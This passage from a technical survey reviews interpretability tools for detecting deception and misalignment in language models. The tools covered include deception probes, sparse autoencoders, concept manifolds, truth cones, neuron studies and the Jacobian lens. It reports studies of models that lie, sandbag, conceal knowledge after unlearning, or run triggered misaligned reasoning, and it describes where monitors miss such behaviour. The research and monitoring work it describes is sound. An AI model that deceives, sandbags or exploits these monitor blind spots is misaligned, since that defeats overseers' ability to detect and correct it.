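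The first metric, polar consistency, measures whether accepting one statement goes with rejecting its opposite:

$$PC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\right]\cdot \mathrm{sign}(s^+ - h^+)\cdot \mathrm{sign}(h^- - s^-).$$

It is close to zero when the probabilities match as they should, and negative when the "Yes" and "No" texts favour opposite statements. The second metric, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

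$$CI = s^+ h^+ + s^- h^-.$$

The first three rows below are Sadiekh and colleagues' illustrations, and the last applies their formulas to a probe that assigns 0.5 to everything.

| What the probe finds | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $h^+$ | $h^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
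| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Is undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A model that consistently accepts harmful claims gets almost the same scores as one that consistently rejects them, because the metrics measure coherence. Sadiekh and colleagues also report how accurately the probe separates safe statements from harmful ones, but this accuracy can distinguish these two models only if the researcher knows which end of the probe's direction means "true", and CCS does not determine that.

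They applied the method to 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. In the larger models, forming opposites by rephrasing instead of negation changed polar consistency by only 0.030 on average and the contradiction index by 0.073. Replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322, so the metrics do respond to negation. But even where the larger models' probes separated safe from harmful statements at least 75% of the time, the median contradiction index was 0.41, which is closer to the undecided row than to either coherent row.

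### Probes for deceptive answers

A deception monitor has to detect when a model is being deceptive, since a model that sometimes lies is honest the rest of the time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known probes for this by training logistic regression on pairs of conversations in which the user tells the model to be honest or to deceive. In one of their tests, a model playing a trading bot can act on an inside tip and then has to answer its manager's questions about the trade.

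*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) follows this recipe closely. In one of its training pairs, the assistant says that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to give false information. The sentence is true both times, so the "deceptive" label reflects the instruction rather than whether the assistant lied. A probe trained on such pairs might detect only the instruction to give false information.

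The researchers therefore tested the probes on lies that the models had not been instructed to tell. Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political subjects, and two Qwen3 models often made false statements about them. The probes still separated many of the false answers from the true ones, which suggests that they had learned more than the wording of the instruction. But asking the same model whether the answer was accurate, as though another model had written it, worked about as well in the smaller model and better in the larger one. The probes take less computation, since the model does not have to write anything. Their performance may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the layer and the wording of the instructions partly by how well the probes did on ten questions about the censored subjects.

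Results on wider sets of lies vary. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used Liars' Bench, a collection of several types of lies from models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the paper that introduced Liars' Bench, existing detectors consistently failed on some types, especially where the transcript alone did not reveal the lie. Goyal and colleagues varied how much of the model a detector could read, starting with the reply and token probabilities, then adding layers from the last one backwards. Adding the last layer helped a lot, and further layers added little. On types of lies missing from the training data, reading more layers sometimes made the detector worse, probably because it had more chances to pick up details specific to the lies it was trained on.

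Detection also gets worse as the definition of deception broadens. On the Gemini transcripts in *AgentDecept*, a combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation had an AUROC of 0.943. But when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it caught only 35.9% of the positive cases, compared with 56.8% for the falsification probe alone.

The difficulty may arise partly because models represent deception in several ways. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to separate deceptive from honest arguments written by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70–80% for models above 7 billion and over 90% for versions trained to reason. They then removed the direction a probe had found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. This produced about 20 directions in a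 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. Some may represent deception itself, and others things that accompany it in these arguments, such as tone.

### Eighteen indicators of misaligned thinking

Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, break misalignment down into 18 indicators instead of looking for a single direction. Each indicator is a small part of the thinking behind misbehaviour, and a linear probe detects whether it is present. An automated pipeline writes the multi-turn conversations used to train the probes. The approach fits the evidence that misbehaviour takes several forms, and an alarm from a particular indicator should be easier to investigate than a general misalignment score.

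*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* tests probes on five kinds of misbehaviour, including strategic deception, self-preservation and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probes reach an AUROC of 0.935 on data from different sources than the training conversations, with few false alarms on ordinary conversations. This matches a strong language model acting as a judge. It is a good result for a monitor that uses little compute, and the probes generalise better than many single-direction probes. But if a judge can detect the misbehaviour equally well by reading the text, most of these cases do not test whether probes can detect misbehaviour that is not evident in the text.

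*Ulterior Motives* describes a more direct test on a continuous thought model, which reasons in vectors instead of written words. The researchers trained the model to respond to two triggers, one that starts misaligned reasoning and one that lets that reasoning affect the answer. They trained a probe to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second, then tested it on prompts with only the first, where the model's reasoning is misaligned but its answer is normal. The probe detected these cases with high accuracy. However, in both training and testing, the first trigger was present in every positive example and absent from every negative one, so a probe that had only learned to detect the trigger would have done just as well.

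The same problem affects attempts to predict an action before a model takes it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) reports negative results for three methods. The first used the difference between a fine-tuned Qwen model and its original, as Syed did. The second probed Llama-3.1-8B after the researchers had written an unsafe opening to its reply, and the third used directions for emotions in a scenario where Gemma-3-27B could use blackmail. A model has to represent the opportunity for blackmail whether or not it will act on it. To show that a probe detects the decision, researchers need cases where the situation is the same but the action differs.

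### The labelling problem

All these tests depend on correctly labelled examples. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that trustworthy examples do not yet exist for the most dangerous kind of deception, strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling an answer as strategic deception requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

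Some behaviour that looks deceptive may be a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues compare this with a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for bias towards certain nationalities and penalised it for any mention of nationality, so it learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. The model may have planned to deceive the monitor or may have picked up a habit of phrasing.

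In other cases the model may be playing a part. In one test from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility beneath the White House and has to tell the president whether it is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it wrote the scene like fiction, describing the agent's posture and expression. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who had most likely written prompts like these, it often answered "an AI safety researcher". A probe that does not flag this response as deceptive might be wrong, or it might be correctly detecting that the model was not trying to fool anybody.

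A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, and it kept saying so even after they told it to stop role-playing. They take this as a sign that the model had accepted the claim. If so, a test that labelled its answers as lies would penalise a detector that correctly classified them as honest.

Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements the model knows to be false instead of strategic deception. Examples are much easier to produce, but this still requires knowing what the model believes. It also misses cases where a model deceives by saying only true things, as the chatbot did when it answered a question about crashes by mentioning regular servicing.

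Another option is to label examples as deceptive when the model states an intention to deceive in its chain of thought. These labels are usually clear, but a detector that does well on them may only recognise deception that the model states in its reasoning. It would need testing on deception that the model does not state there, for which researchers again lack labels. Training model organisms to lie does not avoid the problem, since researchers still have to check whether the model believes what they tried to teach it and whether its lies are more than a trained response.

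Casademunt and colleagues offer the best answer so far to the question of belief. Nobody trained their Qwen3 models to lie for an experiment, and there is good evidence that the models know the censored facts. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model correctly gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on honesty examples about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%, and those examples could not have taught it the additional facts. The results are convincing as examples of withheld knowledge but less convincing as examples of strategic withholding, because censorship training could produce a reflex similar to the refusals Goel and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

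Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that detectors trained on simple lies work on strategic ones, though they do not claim that the detectors will fail. They add that developers would want such evidence before pausing a deployment because of a probe. They see some promise in studying agents, because an agent acts as well as talks. If an agent deletes a file and then reports that the file was never there, the deletion is evidence that it knew the file existed.

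## Sparse autoencoders and concepts that lie on curved surfaces

A probe finds only the concept it was trained to find, and training it usually takes labelled examples, which are hardest to get for strategic deception. A sparse autoencoder needs neither labels nor a concept chosen in advance. It learns a dictionary of features from activations on ordinary text, and researchers can then look through the dictionary to see which concepts it contains. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o.

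### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method grew out of the difficulty of interpreting neurons, the individual units inside a model's MLPs. Anthropic (2023) argued in *Towards Monosemanticity* that neurons are not natural units for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

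The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a separate direction for each concept and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. Any one piece of text involves only a few concepts, so they rarely interfere with one another.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It takes an activation $x$ and computes

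$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(xW), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i\, d_i.$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, the vector $d_i$ is that feature's entry in the dictionary, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed activation. The dictionary often has eight or sixteen times as many features as the activation has entries. Training minimises the loss

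$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

in which the first term is the reconstruction error and $R(z)$ is a penalty for using many features, often the sum of their strengths. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Some designs drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of features to be active at a time.

Suppose the activation is (3,4) and the dictionary contains (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). The autoencoder could write the activation as 3 times the first feature plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Both are exact, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature.

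The training loss does not ensure that a feature means anything to a person or that the model uses it. To find out what a feature represents, researchers read the texts on which it is most active and then steer the model with it. An overseer who does not know what a model is hiding might still notice a suspicious feature, so auditors have tried sparse autoencoders on models with hidden aims.

### Poor results on practical tasks

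In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind built detectors for harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on kinds of prompt that were missing from the training data. Detectors that used sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which worked very well and took little compute. The result was disappointing because a detector limited to a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

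In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of tasks. Averaged over their datasets, probes built on features did worse than logistic regression in every setting they tried. Features seemed more promising for finding mislabelled data and spurious correlations, but simple methods did this about as well. In their post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they describe how an apparent advantage repeatedly disappeared once they had worked hard on the baseline.

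These tests all involved concepts that the researchers could already label, where probes are hardest to beat. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that sparse autoencoders are weaker for acting on known concepts but especially strong for discovering unknown ones. This distinction is sensible because researchers can't train a probe for a concept they haven't thought of.

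It is hard to measure how many of a real model's concepts a sparse autoencoder finds, though, because nobody has a complete list of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by generating artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. The method may work better on real activations, but the absence of a deception feature from a dictionary is still only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

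### Days of the week

Sparse autoencoders and linear probes both rely on the assumption that each concept is a direction. The days of the week don't fit this assumption, because several language models represent them on a loop. A loop is a simple manifold, meaning a curved, low-dimensional surface on which the activations for a concept's values lie.

In an idealised version, with Monday as day 0, day $k$ sits at

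$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

| Day | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday, or Thursday from Friday. Steering can also fail. Subtracting Monday from Tuesday gives (−0.38, 0.78), which should mean "one day later". But adding it to Thursday gives roughly (−1.3, 1.2), a point well outside the loop and still closer to Thursday than to any other day.

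Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for more such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote sentences from templates in which only one thing varied, such as the temperature, and plotted the layer 19 activations along the directions in which the activations differed most. Days formed a loop, and colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it. Ages and temperatures also formed smooth shapes on which neighbouring points had similar meanings.

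To check that the model uses these shapes, they steered activations gradually from one average to the next, for example from Wednesday's to Thursday's. The probabilities of the possible answers changed smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues admit that "manifold" is partly a hopeful name, because whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition is still an open problem.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

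A token usually involves several concepts at once, so Bhalla and colleagues model its activation as a sum of points on different manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i).$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is a position on the manifold for concept $i$, and $f_i$ maps that position into activation space. For a sentence about a cold Tuesday in 1987, the activation might be the sum of a point on the loop of days, a point on the temperature curve and a point on the curve of years. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. They use the formula as a case they can analyse exactly and don't claim that real networks follow it.

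A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the loop of days in different ways. In what the paper calls capture, a small fixed group of features spans the flat subspace that contains the loop. These features represent every day, and only their strengths change from one day to another. In shattering, each feature covers its own stretch of the loop, so one responds to Monday and another to Tuesday. In dilution, many features cover overlapping stretches, and no small group accounts for the whole loop. The reconstruction can be accurate in all of these cases, so a low error does not distinguish between them.

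A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which capture is possible. The manifold must lie in a flat $k$-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary must contain $k$ features that span exactly that subspace. The cosine similarity between any two features in the dictionary must be below $1/(2k-1)$. If the reconstruction error is also small, an ideal sparse decoder will use those $k$ features to reproduce the whole manifold, with an error of about the same size.

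The theorem's conditions are strict. The idealised loop lies in a plane, so $k = 2$ and the limit on similarity is 1/3. If the dictionary contained seven features, one pointing at each day, neighbouring features would have a similarity of 0.62, and the theorem would no longer apply. The theorem concerns a decoder that finds the best sparse sum, while a real autoencoder estimates the strengths in a single step. It also does not establish whether training would produce the right $k$ features.

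To see what training does produce, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from known shapes. They made six versions of each of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed all 48 shapes in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points on a few of the shapes, plus some noise. They then trained autoencoders with 512 features and varied how many could be active at once. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four features could be active. With fewer, the shapes were split across unrelated groups of features, and with more, they became diluted.

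The team also trained five designs of sparse autoencoder on real activations from Llama-3.1-8B and kept the autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variation. For each manifold, they added the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the shape these reproduced. The score kept rising well beyond the number of features needed for capture. On the manifold for calendar years, most of the autoencoders had learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so become active every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current sparse autoencoders dilute manifolds.

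### Putting the features back together

If many features share one manifold, a researcher has to work out which ones belong together. Grouping features that point in similar directions can split up a manifold, because features on opposite sides of a loop point in opposite directions. Grouping features that are often active together can combine features from different manifolds, since two concepts may occur in the same texts and some features are active nearly all the time.

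Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record each feature as $a_i = 1$ if it is active and $-1$ if it is not. They then fit a distribution in which the probability of a whole pattern $a$ is proportional to $e^{F(a)}$, where

$$F(a) = \sum_i b_i a_i + \sum_{i<j} C_{ij}\, a_i a_j.$$

The number $b_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is active overall. After allowing for all the other features, the coupling $C_{ij}$ is positive if features $i$ and $j$ tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active. The couplings also indicate how the autoencoder has divided up a manifold.

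| Outcome | Features active for a given day | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group every time | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Those for that day only | Strongly negative |
| Dilution | Several, overlapping with those for other days | A mixture |

The method therefore groups features with strong couplings of either sign. In a test on Llama, the researchers took the three features most useful for each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature) and compared five ways of sorting the nine features by manifold. Ising couplings separated the three groups cleanly, but similarity of direction did not. The test was small, though, and a simpler measure, the chance that one feature is active given that another is, worked about as well.

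The researchers then ran the method on a whole dictionary without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered manifolds for temperature, colours and political bias, along with one that nobody had described before, which encodes how imprecise or uncertain a scientific measurement is. This is the paper's closest finding to the kind of discovery an auditor would want. However, the uncertainty belongs to the measurements in the text, so the result isn't evidence of how sure the model is of its own answers. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround until someone builds an autoencoder that finds manifolds directly.

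### An explanation for earlier failures

Bhalla and colleagues think curved concepts explain several complaints about sparse autoencoders. Training the same design twice often gives different features, as expected if there are many equally good ways to divide a loop into features. Steering with a single feature is often ineffective or brittle, possibly because it tends to push activations off the manifold, as in the Thursday example. Features are difficult to label one at a time because a single feature may be a fragment of something that makes sense only as a whole.

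This account is plausible, but it fits the DeepMind result less directly, because a linear probe also reads a single direction and it detected harmful intent very well. Dilution could still explain the gap if the autoencoder spreads harmful intent over many features. A detector restricted to a few of them would then miss most of it, while a linear probe can draw on the whole activation. To establish this, researchers would have to show that harmful intent lies on a manifold and that the features divide it up, as Bhalla and colleagues showed for years and days.

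### Refusal, harm and truth

Safety researchers have also moved beyond single directions, but the structures they report are often flat. A subspace contains every combination of a set of directions, including their opposites. A cone contains only the combinations that use no negative amounts:

$$\text{subspace: } \sum_{i} \lambda_i v_i, \qquad \text{cone: } \sum_{i} \lambda_i v_i \ \text{ with every } \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

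With $v_1 = (1,0)$ and $v_2 = (0,1)$, the subspace is the whole plane and the cone is its upper right quarter. If the vectors in a cone all push the model towards accepting a statement, every mixture of them should too. The loop of days is a manifold that can lie in the same plane, but it is a curve, and the meaning of a point depends on its position along the curve.

Work on refusal comes nearest to describing a manifold. In *SOM Directions Are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2026) used self-organising maps, which summarise a cloud of points by a grid of typical ones. They found that several closely related directions describe refusal better than a single direction, and they interpret these directions as pointing to different parts of a curved region.

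For harmful requests, the evidence points to a subspace with very few dimensions. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams, weapons and racial hatred. They then asked how many dimensions the 55 directions really occupy, using the effective rank

$$K = \min\left\{ m : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{55} \sigma_i^2} \ge 0.95 \right\}.$$

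The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the stacked directions, in order of size, and $\sigma_i^2$ measures how much of the directions lies along the $i$th component. In every layer but the second-to-last, $K$ was 1, so the 55 directions were nearly parallel.

Another of their experiments shows that the model does not represent harm along a single line. They removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, and the new directions were again close to parallel with one another. Similar probes can therefore all find the same conspicuous direction even when other directions in the activations hold much the same information.

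The study used only ten harmful prompts for each kind of harm and ten harmless ones. If all 55 probes used the same ten harmless prompts, as the description suggests, some of the shared direction may reflect quirks of those ten. On prompts from other datasets, average accuracy was only 0.65, and the words that scored as most harmful included "say", "top" and "stopped".

### Cones of truth directions

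The question of whether truth has one direction or several came up earlier with negation and with different kinds of statement. Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, approached it by intervention. They had five models answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and searched for up to five perpendicular vectors that control the answers. The search minimised

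$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{add}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{ablate}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{retain}}.$$

The first term is low when adding the vector makes the model accept false statements, and the second is low when ablating the vector makes the model reject true ones. The third keeps replies to unrelated instructions mostly unchanged. The researchers then drew 64 random mixtures from each cone and measured how often ablating them made a correct answer incorrect.

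| Model | 1 direction | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

In the three larger models, nearly every mixture of five directions controls the answers. In the smaller ones, cones with several dimensions work much worse. The same method found no cone for toxicity or for whether a film review is positive, although for toxicity the researchers had no working direction to start from.

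The effects are strong, but the vectors may control agreement instead of truth. The right answer to every true statement was "Yes", so a vector that made the model say "Yes" would have satisfied the first two terms of the loss. Yu and colleagues got similar results with "true" and "false" as the answers, which suggests that the vectors do more than promote one word. Asking whether each statement is false would be a better test, because the right answer to a true statement would then be "No".

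The claim that the cone reveals new facets of truth needs similar caution. Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference-of-means direction captures only one part of the structure, because all but one of the cone's vectors in Gemma-2-9B were perpendicular to it. But the search procedure probably forced these vectors to be perpendicular. Their cosine similarities with the difference-of-means direction are zero to seven decimal places, whereas unrelated vectors in a space of that size would typically have similarities of around ±0.02. Perpendicular vectors can also have the same effect on the output, as happened with emergent misalignment.

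### How much a single direction can miss

A linear probe can work well on one part of a curved concept and fail on the concept as a whole. Measured along Tuesday's direction, Tuesday scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks it out perfectly. But a linear probe for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" fails, because no straight line in the plane of the loop separates those days from the other four.

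Deception might pose this problem, because a model could represent lying, concealing and equivocating at different places on a curve. A probe trained on plain lies would then detect only part of that curve. This would fit the lower detection rates in *AgentDecept* when the definition of deception included concealment and equivocation. However, nobody has shown that models represent deception on a curve, and a separate direction for each kind of deception would also produce lower rates.

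In the harmfulness experiment, a second probe worked almost as well after the first probe's direction was removed. A model could therefore, in principle, still represent a concept that no longer shows up along the direction a monitor reads, so a low score on one direction is weak evidence that the concept is absent. Reading several directions makes the monitor less likely to miss it.

None of the results on manifolds, cones and subspaces involves a model hiding something. The manifolds represent subjects such as days, colours and temperatures, the harmfulness probes detect what a prompt is about, and the refusal results concern behaviour that is visible in the output. The truth cones are the closest to latent knowledge, but they were found in models that answered simple questions openly and almost always correctly. The toxic persona feature is still better evidence about misalignment than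 any of these results, although it is a single direction.

### Whether single neurons are readable after all

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they thought neurons were unreadable, but in late 2026 several of them challenged that belief. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that the early examples of superposition were misreadings. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model with the cat-and-car neuron, had seemed easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

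Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the essay treats these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures could be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff for ignoring weak activations.

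Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide the technical evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given short descriptions of neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though comparing against random text made the task easier. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

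*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This finding is narrower than the claim that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron can add the same thing in unrelated contexts. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

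Even if every neuron were readable, a model would still be hard to read because it uses so many neurons for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also notes that Tigges and colleagues left out an expert that processes every token, and that including it raises the share of neurons kept under their rule from about 8% to about 18%. These figures cover only how many neurons matter, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested whether 90% of them have one main function.

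Opinion within Anthropic also varies. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still describes neurons as contributing to several features depending on context. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that both sides could be partly right, because models may compress concepts in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Most of the probes described so far read the residual stream, so they would still have to deal with overlapping concepts.

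The neuron work has an advantage over the studies of manifolds because some of it deals with things models were trained to hide. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but needed no labels. The researchers also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous facts about cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. Knowledge hidden this way is latent in the strict sense, and an evaluator who looked only at the model's answers could conclude that the model lacked it.

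## Tools that turn activations into words

A researcher who finds an active feature or neuron still has to work out what it means, usually by reading many passages that activate it. Several tools avoid this step by converting an activation directly into words. The simplest produce a ranked list of tokens, while others answer questions about an activation or write a short description of it. Answers and descriptions are easier to read than a list but harder to trust, because a language model writes them and can make things up.

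### The logit lens

After its last layer, a model rescales the final activation and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation from an earlier layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm is the rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if its remaining layers added nothing.

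*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tried this on a 34-layer Gemma model with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue with "eight legs", the model has to identify the animal as a spider, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the lower layers, the top tokens were ordinary continuations such as "been" and "not". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

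The logit lens works badly in earlier layers because they may arrange information differently from the final layer. Suppose activations have two entries, and the final layer uses the first for "spider" and the second for "ant". If a middle layer swaps the two, the activation (0.2, 1) represents a spider there, but the logit lens ranks "ant" first.

The logit lens also detects only next-token predictions, but a model often represents things that it will need later or not at all. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, gives the example of a sentence that begins "Michael Jordan" in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026). The model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

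An older refinement, the tuned lens, fits a linear map for each layer so that the layer's decoded activations match the model's final output. This corrects for differences in how layers represent information, but it can hide the intermediate steps. If "spider" in a middle layer usually leads to "eight" at the end, the best-fitting map will turn "spider" into "eight".

### How the Jacobian lens works

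Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later in the text. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the fact that a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ also changes the final layer's vectors, at the same token and at later ones. The matrix of these rates of change is the Jacobian. They compute it for many tokens in 1,000 passages of ordinary text and take the average:

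$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{s \,\le\, u}\; \frac{\partial\, h_L^{(u)}}{\partial\, h_\ell^{(s)}}.$$

Here $L$ is the final layer, $s$ is the position of the token whose activation changes, and $u$ is the position at which they measure the effect. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's output step as before:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

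In the two-entry example, the later layers swap the entries, so the Jacobian is the matrix that swaps them. It turns (0.2, 1) into (1, 0.2), so "spider" comes first.

The averaging separates the concept from its use in any one passage. The spider concept makes the model more likely to write "eight" in one text and "web" in another. Over many texts, these specific effects should matter less than the general tendency to write "spider". On the Gemma prompt, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything relevant.

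The lens is most useful in a model's middle layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through. In earlier layers its top tokens are mostly noise, and in later layers they are mostly the words the model is about to write.

Researchers can also use the lens to detect a chosen subject. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this by adding up the probabilities the lens assigns to a fixed group of words.

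### The J-space

The lens provides one vector for every token in the vocabulary, which is more vectors than an activation has entries. Unlimited mixtures of them could probably reproduce any activation, so Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few at a time. They define the J-space as the set of all points of the form

$$\sum_{t \in S} c_t v_t, \qquad c_t \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k,$$

where $v_t$ is the lens vector for token $t$, $S$ is a set of tokens and $k$ is usually no more than 25. Each choice of tokens gives a cone, and the J-space consists of all these cones together. Any activation then splits into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

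About 25 lens vectors are typically active at once in the middle layers, but they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens output at a time. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that the method inflates the count because several tokens can describe one object or scene. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once, and that being conscious of something consists of this availability. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space plays a similar role in a model, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

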